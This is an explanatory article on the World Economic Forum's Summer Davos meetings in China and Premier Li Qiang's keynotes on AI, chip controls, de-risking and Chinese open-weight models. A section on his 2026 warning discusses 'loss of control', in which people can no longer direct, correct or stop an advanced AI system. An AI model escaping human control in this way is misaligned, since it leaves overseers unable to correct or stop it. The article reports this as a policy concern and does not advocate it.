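# AI at Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in China

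## What Summer Davos is and why China's premier speaks there

Summer Davos is the common name for the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, a three-day conference that the World Economic Forum holds each summer in Tianjin or Dalian, two port cities in northern China. About 1,800 executives, officials, academics and start-up founders now attend. China's premier, the head of its government, gives the opening address. Li Qiang has spoken at every meeting since he became premier in March 2023, and has devoted a growing part of his speeches to artificial intelligence.

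The German engineer Klaus Schwab founded the Forum, a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva, in 1971. Its mission, according to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), is to improve the state of the world through "public-private cooperation", which in practice means bringing company heads and ministers together. It employs more than 1,000 people and has no power to make rules. Most people know it for its January meeting in the Swiss resort of Davos, which in 2026 drew almost 3,000 participants, including 64 heads of state and government and 830 chief executives.

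### How the meeting came to China

Schwab's dealings with Beijing go back to the start of China's economic reforms. According to *Bring the World Economic Forum to China* (2022), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Schwab invited the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping to Davos in 1978. Deng didn't attend but sent a delegation to the 1979 meeting, and three months later Schwab visited Beijing with a European business group that included 20 chief executives. In 2005 Schwab proposed a second Davos, in China. The Forum opened a Beijing office the next year and invited coastal cities to bid for the event, according to *What is 'Summer Davos'?* on its website. The ministry doesn't mention the bidding and says Schwab visited many cities before picking Dalian and Tianjin.

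The name "New Champions" refers to companies that had already established themselves in their home markets and looked ready to become global leaders. The Forum signed up 125 of them as members, 40% from Asia, at the first meeting, held in Dalian in September 2007. Dalian then hosted in odd years and Tianjin in even ones. *Tianjin's leaders say they're ready to host 10th Summer Davos* (Zhang and Wu, 2016) lists Tianjin's meetings, which fit this pattern. The pandemic interrupted the rotation after 2019. In-person meetings resumed in Tianjin in 2023, so Dalian now hosts in even years. The 2026 meeting was Dalian's ninth, according to *Summer Davos to open in Dalian with record participation* (Dalian Municipal People's Government, 2026).

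The Forum says its January meeting in Davos deals with the year ahead and geopolitics, while the Chinese meeting looks about ten years out and gives more room to emerging economies, new technology and young companies. The guest lists also differ, which probably matters more to Beijing. In January 2026 China sent a vice-premier, He Lifeng, to Davos, where Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz were also on the programme. In Dalian five months later the premier was the host, and the six visiting heads of government came from Guinea, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Bangladesh, Montenegro and Mongolia. *Summer Davos kicks off in China*, from the newsletter International Intrigue, observed that smaller economies at the 2023 meeting got attention that bigger players take up at Davos. A Chinese premier with a message to deliver also faces less competition for attention there.

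Li Qiang took over the speaking slot from his predecessor, Li Keqiang, who first appeared at the 2013 meeting in Dalian. Li Keqiang introduced a national policy of support for start-ups at the 2014 meeting in Tianjin. He was due to speak again in 2015, and the World Economic Forum's *Chinese Premier Li Keqiang to Address 9th 'Summer Davos' in Dalian* (2015) already included a remark about mitigating the negative effects of automation and AI.

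| Year | City | Dates | Theme | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tianjin | 27–29 June | Entrepreneurship: The Driving Force of the Global Economy | Over 1,500 |
| 2024 | Dalian | 25–27 June | Next Frontiers for Growth | Over 1,600 |
| 2025 | Tianjin | 24–26 June | Entrepreneurship for a New Era | About 1,800 |
| 2026 | Dalian | 23–25 June | Innovating at Scale | Over 1,800 |

The attendance figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the World Economic Forum's *Leaders Call for Innovation, Entrepreneurship and Global Cooperation to Revitalize Growth* (2023) and *Annual Meeting of the New Champions 2024* (2024). For 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) had announced over 1,700 attendees, and *Summer Davos in China's Tianjin Draws Record 1,800 Attendees* (Liang, Huang and Yuan, 2025) reported the higher number from the meeting itself. The claims of record attendance in 2025 and 2026 are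 true only for the years since the pandemic, because Dalian drew 2,066 delegates from 101 countries and regions in 2019, according to Invest in China's *Dalian and Summer Davos Forum join hands for 8th time*.

None of the four themes mentions AI, although it has been in the programme throughout. The Forum's 2023 list of the top ten emerging technologies, published around the time of the Tianjin meeting, included generative AI. In 2024 "entrepreneurship in the age of AI" was one of six programme headings. China Daily reported that before the 2026 meeting Gao Weiqi, an official of China's state planning commission, put AI first among the fields the meeting would focus on, ahead of new energy, biomedicine and quantum technology.

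### What happens over the three days

The premier gives the keynote at the opening plenary, and the Chinese government publishes the text in full. In 2024 he gave the speech on the first day, 25 June, according to China's State Council.

Li Qiang also holds a separate symposium with business representatives, who speak first and then hear his reply. About 160 representatives from more than 30 countries and regions took part in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier exchanges ideas with entrepreneurs at Summer Davos* (2025). Li told them that China's vast base of users helps new technology and industry reinforce each other, and that foreign firms had ample room for joint research in China. In 2026 about 150 came, and Li used part of his reply to address a trade complaint. Xinhua's *Chinese premier attends symposium with business representatives at Summer Davos* (2026) paraphrases him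 as saying that Chinese industry's competitiveness "is not propped up by subsidies" and that the subsidies China does pay comply with World Trade Organization rules.

Neither report from Xinhua, the state news agency, names any executives, and the only views they attribute to the companies are confidence in China and plans to invest more. The reports are good evidence of what the premier wanted foreign businesses to hear, but much weaker evidence of what those businesses told him.

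Most of the timetable consists of panels and workshops. The Forum ran more than 160 sessions in 2023, and its chair for Greater China, Chen Liming, promised over 200 for 2024 in China Daily's *Chen Liming* (2024). The public can watch only some of them. The Forum livestreamed over 50 sessions in 2025, including the opening plenary, and promised a similar number for 2026 in *Global Leaders Gather in Dalian for Summer Davos* (2026), with titles such as "US and China: From Here to Where?" and "What's the Limit for AI-First Enterprises". If the total is still near 200, about three in four sessions are not streamed. Participants also meet privately, and *WEF in China* (2024), by the German broadcaster DW, reports that the design of the Dalian conference centre lets staff quickly set up extra rooms for confidential talks.

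The Forum also uses the meeting to present its Technology Pioneers, a yearly list of start-ups from around the world that it considers promising. The 2023 list had 100 start-ups, and the 2026 list covered fields from robotics to quantum technology. Since 2025 the Forum has also chosen working applications of AI in a second selection, MINDS. Almost half of the MINDS finalists were Chinese, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026*.

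### Who pays, who sets the programme and what each side gains

Companies supply most of the Forum's money. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* shows revenue of 468.5 million Swiss francs for the year to June 2025. Partnership and membership brought in 286.7 million, about 61%, and fees for taking part in meetings brought in another 39.6 million. The accounts don't list the meeting in China separately, so its cost to the Forum is unknown.

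It is also unclear how much the Chinese side pays, though it plainly pays something. After the 2012 meeting, the World Economic Forum thanked Tianjin for its "full and generously provided support" in its *Annual Meeting of the New Champions 2012 Creating the Future Economy* (2012). Security alone must be expensive. Dalian's police counted more than 50,000 officer deployments, 9,000 vehicle deployments and 600 boat deployments for the 2017 meeting, according to a Dalian newspaper cited in *大連市政治・経済情勢週報* (2017), a weekly digest of local news from the Consular Office of Japan in Dalian. These counts are cumulative, so an officer on duty for three days is counted three times. In 2024 DW's reporter found a renamed subway station, cleared access roads and volunteers with weeks of training. Most likely, the Forum covers its own staff and programme from company fees, while Chinese public money pays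 for policing and much of the hospitality. It is unclear who pays for the hall.

Formally, the Forum sets the programme. Its Global Programming Group steers the strategy and delivery of its big gatherings and led the 2025 meeting in Tianjin, while its Beijing office helps to plan the event each year. The Chinese partner is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body for which Gao works and which he calls the Forum's "host agency" in China. The Forum and the NDRC signed a ten-year agreement in Davos in January 2017, with President Xi Jinping present. They made Summer Davos the core of their cooperation and promised to keep consulting each other on topics and activities, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Alois Zwinggi, who signed for the Forum as head of operations, is now its president. The ten years end in January 2027. The host city also makes its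 own arrangements. Dalian's vice-mayor signed a memorandum during the January 2026 meeting in Davos, according to Zhang (2026), in *'Dalian Night' event previews Summer Davos Forum host city*.

The Forum's public description of the agreement does not specify how far the consultation reaches or whether Beijing could remove a session or a speaker. The 2026 programme offers mixed evidence. One of its five guiding questions concerned the next phase of China's economy, and one livestreamed session was billed as an explanation of the new Five-Year Plan, a topic that suits the planning commission. Yet the Forum's text on that question listed property, demographics and debt among China's structural problems, which a host with full control would be unlikely to publicise.

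Chinese officials have said openly what they want from the meetings. At the 2017 signing, the NDRC's chairman, Xu Shaoshi, said that the meetings gave the world a fuller picture of China and helped Chinese companies find partners and enter foreign markets. In 2026, Gao expected the Dalian meeting to display China's economic achievements and convey its confidence in opening up. That year, 1,000 senior executives attended, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026*. Local officials also approach executives individually. Suhas Gopinath, head of the Indian technology firm Globals, told DW that Dalian's government had contacted him before the 2024 meeting, suggested people to see and supplied a student as interpreter.

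In return, the Forum can offer its paying partners a yearly session with China's premier, which no other event gives them. China was among the regions where the Forum's partnerships grew strongly in 2024–25. Schwab also benefited personally, receiving a Chinese state medal for friendship in 2018.

The host cities hope for investment. On 8 September 2007, the last day of the first meeting, the American chipmaker Intel broke ground on a $2.5 billion factory in Dalian. Chinese media credited this and other foreign projects to a "Davos effect", though Intel had already announced the factory in March.

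### Chip controls, de-risking and open-weight models

In October 2022, before Li Qiang first spoke in Tianjin, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It would refuse most applications. Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them, so the controls target the input that Chinese developers find hardest to replace. Washington has since changed the rules several times, tightening them in 2023 and allowing some sales again in 2025. American officials described the approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and Li Qiang uses the phrase as a criticism.

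De-risking is broader and mostly European in origin. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, popularised the term in a speech in March 2023 as a milder alternative to "decoupling", which means cutting economic ties altogether. A government that wants to de-risk keeps trading with China but tries not to depend on it for things such as battery materials or telecoms equipment. The leaders of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, adopted the word that May. In June Li Qiang criticised it in Tianjin and urged companies to make their own decisions, International Intrigue reported. Summer Davos was a sensible place to say so, because much of the work of de-risking, such as finding a second supplier or moving a factory, falls to companies, and the people who make those choices were in the audience.

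Open-weight models are part of a separate argument over who gets to use AI once it is built. A trained model contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it answers a question. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it without the developer's permission and adapt it by further training, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Chinese officials usually call such models "open-source", but in software that term means releasing everything a stranger would need to study and rebuild the product. For an AI model, this would include the training code and detailed information about the data, which developers who publish their weights often withhold.

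## The Chinese government's case in Li Qiang's keynotes, 2023 to 2026

Li Qiang objects to chip controls and de-risking on economic grounds, and his basic argument has hardly changed in four years. He argues that world growth is weak, that new technology is the way to revive it, and that innovation depends on people and companies working across borders, so countries that put up barriers damage their own prospects as well as everyone else's. In 2023 he cited AI as one example of a helpful new technology. By 2026 he was using it as evidence for openness and also warning that technology might escape control.

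The published texts leave out some of what Li said on stage, which makes them a little more careful than the speeches. In 2023 he called de-risking and reducing dependence "false propositions", as Vanham (2023) reported in Fortune. Xinhua's *Chinese premier warns against so-called 'de-risking'* (2023) also covered his criticism. But the term "de-risking" doesn't appear in the published text, *Premier Li Qiang's opening remarks at the 14th Annual Meeting* (2023), where Li opposes only "the politicization of economic issues". In 2026 he praised two Chinese companies by name, Huawei and the robot maker Unitree, according to *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (Chan, 2026). Neither name is in the official version.

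### Why barriers are supposed to hurt the countries that build them

Li made the growth argument most fully in Dalian in 2024, in *Full text of Li Qiang's address at opening plenary* (2024). He pointed to three industrial revolutions since the 1760s, based on steam, electricity and information technology. Each set off a surge of growth that faded once the technology had delivered most of what it could. Li thought the world was in one of these slow periods, when returns on investment fall and companies compete harder for existing customers. He held this competition partly responsible for geopolitical conflict and the backlash against globalisation, which would make protectionism a result of slow growth as well as a cause of it.

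Li saw a new set of industries as the way out, and he had two reasons for thinking that they need open borders. The first is that major scientific advances usually draw on wide cooperation. The second is that a company that can sell to the whole world spreads its research costs over more customers and learns from more of them. In *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (2026), he said that a connected global market "significantly reduces innovation costs". Barriers take away that advantage, and in *China Premier Li Qiang's address to the Annual Meeting* (2025) he said that they also lead to waste, because companies build a second factory or supply chain for political reasons.

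Li concluded from this in 2024 that a "small yard, high fence" policy fails to stop others from advancing and "only ends up constraining oneself". An English bulletin from China's State Council has a blunter translation, in which the policy fails to stifle "opponents" and shackles the hands and feet of those who adopt it.

Li didn't apply this argument to chips in any detail, but it extends to them easily. An American chipmaker that cannot sell to China loses revenue that could have paid for its next design, while its former customers have a strong reason to finance a Chinese rival. His argument has some support. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that performed as well as the top American systems despite using less powerful chips, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. This is good evidence that export controls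 had not stopped Chinese progress, but they may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with better chips.

A larger gap in the argument is that Li barely addressed the security case for chip controls. Washington restricts chips because it fears that they will improve China's military systems and erode America's technological lead, as Dawn also notes. Someone with those fears can accept everything Li says about growth and still think the controls are worth the lost growth. In 2025 Li asked executives to urge all sides "not to turn trade into a political or security issue", which assumes that the security concern is misplaced. His case is therefore much stronger against broad de-risking, which affects many ordinary goods, than against narrow controls on chips with military uses.

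China also follows a policy of self-reliance, which Li praised in the same 2026 speech in which he said that no country could succeed alone. *China shock 2.0*, by the Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Fisgin and colleagues (2026), dates the renewed emphasis on self-reliance to 2018 and identifies American tariffs and restrictions on the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE as the turning point. Beijing can fairly say that it was responding to pressure, and European governments that worry about depending on China for battery materials can say much the same.

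### AI in the speeches of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Li mentioned AI once in his 2023 speech, which was mostly about recovery from the pandemic. He contrasted the visible barriers of the pandemic years, such as limits on meeting face to face, with "invisible barriers" that some people were putting up between countries. He said AI and digital technology were "creating more favorable conditions for economic globalization", but didn't explain why. Presumably he meant that software and online services cross borders more cheaply than goods do.

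A year later Li named AI, green energy and biomedicine as new fields of business, and expected many sectors to grow into "multi-trillion-dollar pillar industries". But he still presented AI mainly as a future prospect, and cited electric vehicles, lithium batteries and solar panels as examples of what Chinese companies had already achieved.

In the 2024 speech, Li also linked AI to harm for the first time in the four speeches. He said that AI and big data could cause structural unemployment, in which workers' skills no longer match the jobs on offer. He also mentioned economic inequality and an "AI divide" between those who can build and use AI and those who cannot. He asked governments to "coordinate the development and governance of new technologies", update their laws in time and train vulnerable groups. These are problems of distribution, in which AI works as intended but some people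 or countries lose out. They also fit his main argument, since a country cut off from new technology would fall on the wrong side of the divide.

In 2025 Li shifted his focus to trade. He said that governments had introduced more than 1,200 discriminatory trade barriers in 2024, up from an average of just over 200 a year before the pandemic, and that cross-border investment had fallen about 40% from its peak. He again mentioned AI only once, saying in a sentence about high-speed trains and electric cars that it "is empowering thousands of industries". He also said, for the first time in these keynotes, that "China's innovation is open and open-source". He offered to share home-grown technology with the world.

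That changed Li's argument for openness. In 2024 he had mostly asked other countries to keep technology flowing, but in 2025 he presented China as a supplier of it. DeepSeek's success five months earlier probably helped, because the company had published its model's weights and given him a famous example, although he didn't name it.

Li said nothing about the risks of AI or how to govern it. But at the same plenary, Børge Brende, then the Forum's president, put AI governance first in a list of global challenges, according to the World Economic Forum's *Premier Li Qiang Calls for Openness, Innovation and Shared Growth* (2025).

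### Tokens, downloads and "China opportunity 2.0"

By 2026 AI had become Li's leading example of Chinese innovation. Li cited a figure for tokens as evidence of "explosive growth" in the sector. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model processes and produces, such as words, parts of words or Chinese characters. Companies usually charge by the token for both the user's question and the model's answer. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, introduced an official Chinese word for token, *ciyuan*, and called tokens a "settlement unit" between the supply of technology and commercial demand.

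Li said China was using "several hundred trillion" tokens a day by the end of May, more than any other country. Two months earlier, Liu's agency had given lower but more exact figures: 100 billion a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026). The March figure comes to about 100,000 tokens a day for every person in China. If Li meant 300 trillion or more, use at least doubled between March and the end of May. In July, the deputy head of a Chinese telecoms research academy was still citing the March figure, according to TechNode (2026).

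Token use can grow this much without a similar rise in users. TechNode links the increase to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and may call a model repeatedly after one instruction. Token counts therefore measure how much work the models do and are a poor guide to how many people benefit. Li gave no source for the world ranking. The Chinese text published by Xinhua uses the phrase *quanqiu lingxian*, "world-leading", which can mean either first or among the leaders.

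For his other AI figure, Li said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese open-weight models more than 10 billion times. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had published the same total in April, and an official of China's industry ministry repeated it in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Officials evidently reuse the figure as a round milestone.

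Li used the downloads to answer the idea of a "China shock 2.0". The original China shock was the surge of exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which hurt many American manufacturing towns. Gordon Hanson and David Autor, two of the economists who studied it, now warn of a second one in advanced industries, including AI, aviation and robotics, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. De Soyres and colleagues found that China's share of world exports rose from 13.1% in 2018 to 16.3% in 2024, while its share of imports rose only modestly. China's trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025.

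Two days before the keynote, China Daily's *'China Shock' seen as cover of protectionism* (2026) quoted experts who dismissed the "China Shock" idea as a political shield for protectionist policies. Li was more diplomatic, saying that some people were anxious about Chinese innovation and offering a competing slogan, "China opportunity 2.0". He said that China had given the world "market dividends" in the past through its many customers and low costs, and now also offered "innovation dividends".

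Li said the new opportunity for foreign companies was help with innovation and high-return investments. He noted that foreign investors had set up 14,000 firms in scientific research and technical services in China in 2025, 27.2% more than the year before. For the world as a whole, he said, the opportunity meant "more accessible advanced technologies and widely shared outcomes", especially for developing countries that need affordable products. His main evidence was the downloads, along with Chinese research facilities open to foreign scientists and a space station about to receive foreign astronauts.

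Both slogans can be accurate, because they describe effects on different people. A free Chinese model is useful to a start-up in Nairobi and unwelcome to an American company that sells access to its own. Li spoke about buyers, investors and poorer countries, while those who warn of a second shock are thinking of competing manufacturers and their workers. Li replied to them most directly elsewhere in the speech, when he said that China's imports had grown 20.5% in the first five months of 2026, much faster than its exports. That is relevant to the imbalance the Federal Reserve economists describe, but five months is a short time compared with a trend that began in 2018. Because China imports less than it exports, imports have to grow faster than exports just to stop the surplus from widening.

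Li also rejected the view that subsidies explain the success of Chinese products, and said that China couldn't afford so many. The official English version sounds like a complete denial, but in the Chinese text he denies only that the products depend "mainly" on subsidies, which is easier to defend. Chan's report of the spoken version also includes "mainly".

### The warning about loss of control

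In a passage on AI near the end of the 2026 keynote, Li said technology had never advanced so fast, and that some people call this a "Cambrian moment", after the period more than 500 million years ago when many major groups of animals first appeared. But he warned that "the risks of losing control and ethical lapses are also mounting", and that without governance to match, "the fallout could be severe".

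The Chinese text is somewhat stronger than the official English. In Chinese, Li says that inadequate governance is "very likely" (*hen keneng*) to have serious consequences, where the English has only "could". He also says that uncontrollability itself has risen markedly, while in the English only "the risk of uncontrollability" is rising. The Chinese phrase for losing control is *jishu shikong*, "technology out of control". AI is the subject of the sentence, so the warning certainly covers AI, but it may cover other technologies too. A translation by the French news agency AFP, in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*, kept the word "technology" but also used "could".

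What Li meant by control is less clear. AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. Chinese officials use "control" more loosely. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She thinks *shikong* probably refers to AI systems going wrong, but doubts that Chinese leaders share many safety researchers' concern about systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended. Li probably meant the term broadly. Later in the speech he worried about technologies becoming "sources of chaos that undermine peace and stability", which sounds more like misuse by people than a machine that resists them.

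Three weeks after Li spoke, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should "forestall loss of control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, 2026). Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which Xi applied the term specifically to AI. But Xi had raised the same danger in January, when he discussed future technologies in general at a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo. Li's phrase about "technology" is close to that usage, so he was most likely repeating an established line.

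Some evidence suggests that the warning was more than a courtesy to foreign guests. On 29 June, five days after the speech, Li chaired a meeting of China's cabinet that called for "holding the bottom line on AI safety" and for better testing and certification, according to Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026). But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and pay much less attention to AI that might escape human control.

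Li also treated openness and control as separate subjects in his speech and left the conflict between them unresolved. The downloads he counted as a benefit are also copies that no regulator can reach. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes a related point in the DigiChina forum, that releasing open models becomes riskier as the models become more powerful. Li could have replied that today's models already help poorer countries, while the worst dangers lie in the future.

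### Why the language on governance came and went

Li mentioned AI by name once in 2023, three times in 2024, once in 2025 and five times in 2026. He also made more statements about governing it in 2024 and 2026 than in 2023 and 2025.

| Keynote | AI as growth | Openness | Harms from AI | Governance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Helps globalisation | Opposes "invisible barriers" | None | None |
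| 2024 | A new industry, with green energy and biomedicine | Opposes "small yard, high fence" | Unemployment, inequality, AI divide | Coordinate it with development; update laws |
| 2025 | At work in thousands of industries | Chinese innovation is "open and open-source" | None | None |
| 2026 | "Explosive growth" | Over 10 billion downloads of Chinese models | Loss of control, ethical lapses | Better rules and regulation, with China taking part |

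In 2026, Li promised that China would take part in global AI governance "in a responsible and constructive manner" and work with others to improve rules, make regulation more effective and reduce risks. This is the clearest commitment in the four speeches, though he named no rule, institution or deadline.

Beijing was still interested in AI in 2025, despite the gap in Li's keynotes that year. At the Forum's Swiss meeting in Davos in January 2024, Li called AI a "double-edged sword" that posed risks to security and ethics, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). He also said that humans must control machines and that AI development needed a red line, Caixin Global (2024) reported. At the same meeting a year later, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a fast car whose driver can't confidently accelerate without control of the brakes, according to Cao's *Chinese vice premier calls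 for responsible AI global governance* (2025). China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, a month after his silence on AI in Tianjin.

The subject of each year's speech explains the pattern better. In 2023 and 2025 the meeting's theme was entrepreneurship, and Li talked mainly about recovery and trade. Fortune (2025) took his 2025 remarks on a changing world economy as a thinly veiled reference to Donald Trump's tariffs. The 2024 theme, new sources of growth, and the 2026 theme, innovation at scale, led more naturally to technology and its side effects. Four speeches are too few to prove the link, but they are enough to show that what Li leaves out in any one year is a poor guide to Chinese policy.

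In 2026 Li dropped unemployment, inequality and the AI divide, even though concern about AI and jobs had grown, and spoke of losing control instead. The themes don't explain this change, but Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing in the DigiChina forum, offers a plausible reason. While Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. As Chinese companies caught up, those dangers became partly China's own, and the government, which wanted to lead on AI abroad, had to show that it took them seriously.

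## Chinese AI companies at the meeting and the dispute over openness

Li praises Chinese open-weight models, but their developers have been hard to find among the public speakers at Summer Davos. In 2025 and 2026 the Chinese companies that spoke about AI mostly made robots, cars, batteries or factory software. The Forum's daily accounts of the last day in 2025 and the first two days in 2026 list no speakers from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Zhipu, four of the best-known developers of open models.

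### Who spoke for China's AI industry

The 2025 meeting had a panel on China's approach to AI. The speakers listed in the World Economic Forum's *Understanding China's Approach to AI* (2025) included Wang Xingxing, founder of Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged robots; Zhou Yunjie, head of the appliance maker Haier; Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California; and Li Haitao, dean of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. The Forum's live blog, *Day 3 at ‘Summer Davos’ 2025* (2025), quotes both academics but neither businessman.

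Unitree is based in Hangzhou, the eastern city where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters. *Hangzhou-based enterprises shine at Summer Davos Forum* (2025) lists four more companies from the city at the meeting: BrainCo, which makes devices that read brain signals; DEEP Robotics; the biotechnology firm Bota Bio; and Deep Principle, which applies AI to chemistry. Ma, Yin and Xiao reported in *AI发展获嘉宾关注* that many guests stopped to look at humanoid robots and brain-reading devices, and that people they interviewed kept bringing up DeepSeek. Another exhibitor showed a robot hand with only four fingers and told LINE Today that the hand would cut users' costs by 20% without any loss of function.

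The 2026 speakers came mainly from established industries. Robin Zeng, founder of the battery maker CATL, said that China's 40 million or more electric cars sit parked for about 23 hours a day and could each become a "token factory", part of the infrastructure that AI runs on. Liu Zongchang of Foxconn Industrial Internet described factories that adjust themselves in real time, with AI helping operators rather than replacing them. *Day 1 at Summer Davos 2026* (Feingold, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Zhou Yuxiang of Black Lake, a factory software company, and Sabrina Peng Yijie of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Peng described how women had changed the design of one of Ant's health products.

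The model developers may have sent people to closed sessions, which these accounts don't cover. Moonshot, at least, doesn't avoid the Forum, since its president, Yutong Zhang, spoke at the Swiss meeting in January 2026 alongside Dowson Tong of Tencent, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. The World AI Conference in Shanghai is probably a better place for these companies to find customers. Zhipu restated its commitment to open source there in July, according to Yicai Global's *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (2026).

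### Cheap, wide use and the frontier

Speakers in 2025 argued that China's strength lay in using AI cheaply and widely. Angela Zhang saw "less emphasis on training the next powerful frontier model" and more on raising productivity and cutting costs. Zhu Min, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, expected AI to affect "every industrial sector". He thought China already had the data policy it needed, along with Huawei's computing and DeepSeek's software. Li Haitao stressed the number of trained engineers and compared them to football players, saying that a country with enough of them eventually gets a team to the World Cup.

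Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University gave an economic reason for this approach in a podcast that the World Economic Forum (2026) recorded after the Dalian meeting. She said American capital markets can put large sums into frontier research, while China has less to spend and spreads it across industries where it has factories and data. Government policy also supports this approach. Gong Ke of Nankai University told the January panel in Davos that the official "AI Plus" plan aims for 70% penetration of AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*.

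There is less evidence that wide use has benefited companies. One panel in Dalian began from the claim that 97% of organisations are deploying AI but most see little effect on profits, and one of its speakers, Feng Junlan, said companies' data and systems weren't ready. Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, said in another podcast by the World Economic Forum (2026) that there was little evidence worldwide of AI transforming whole organisations. She thought Asia was further ahead because of its industrial base, but gave no productivity figures. Without a comparison of similar Chinese and American firms, it is hard to tell whether China's greater use of AI has brought greater benefits.

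The contrast with the frontier was already somewhat overstated in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, judges that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024. Chinese developers have stayed close since then. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led the index with 368.

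| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 2026 | 175 |

The lag for K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days to 93 within a month just because time passed, so any single figure depends heavily on the date. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a steadier average, which puts the best open-weight models four months behind since January 2026. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests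 are probably a better guide to how it handles new problems. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

Chinese models are no longer always the cheap option either. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* found them drastically cheaper to use than American ones. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot is trying to match the best models and charging accordingly, which isn't the strategy Angela Zhang described, though cheaper Chinese models still fit her description.

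### What ten billion downloads can show

Li's figure of more than 10 billion downloads is larger than the world's population, so it can't be a count of users. One person may download several versions of a model, and automated systems often download the same files every time they start. But a single download can serve millions of people if a company builds a popular product on it. Li gave no source for the total, and there seems to be no independent count to compare it with.

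A few models probably account for much of it. The newsletter Interconnects describes the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", because so many developers compete in that market. Model-hosting websites could clarify much of this by publishing downloads by model and country, excluding automated repeats. Cloud companies' figures on how many tokens Chinese models process outside China would be even more useful, because they would measure how much the models are used.

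A developer may also be able to download a model but not run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even if a developer stored each one in half a byte, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A start-up in a poor country would have to rent such a model from a cloud company. It could still benefit from the open weights, since many companies can host the same model and compete on price, whereas Anthropic decides who may sell access to Claude. Smaller models, which run on a single computer, come closest to the widely shared technology that Li described.

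### Whether companies will keep publishing their weights

A developer that has published one model doesn't have to publish the next. Kendra Schaefer pointed out in the DigiChina forum that larger models cost more to train, which pushes companies towards closed models that bring in more revenue. Nathan Lambert similarly argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term contest between open and closed models is more about economics than ability. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, but Asia Society thinks the leaders' agreement on open weights may be less durable than they believe.

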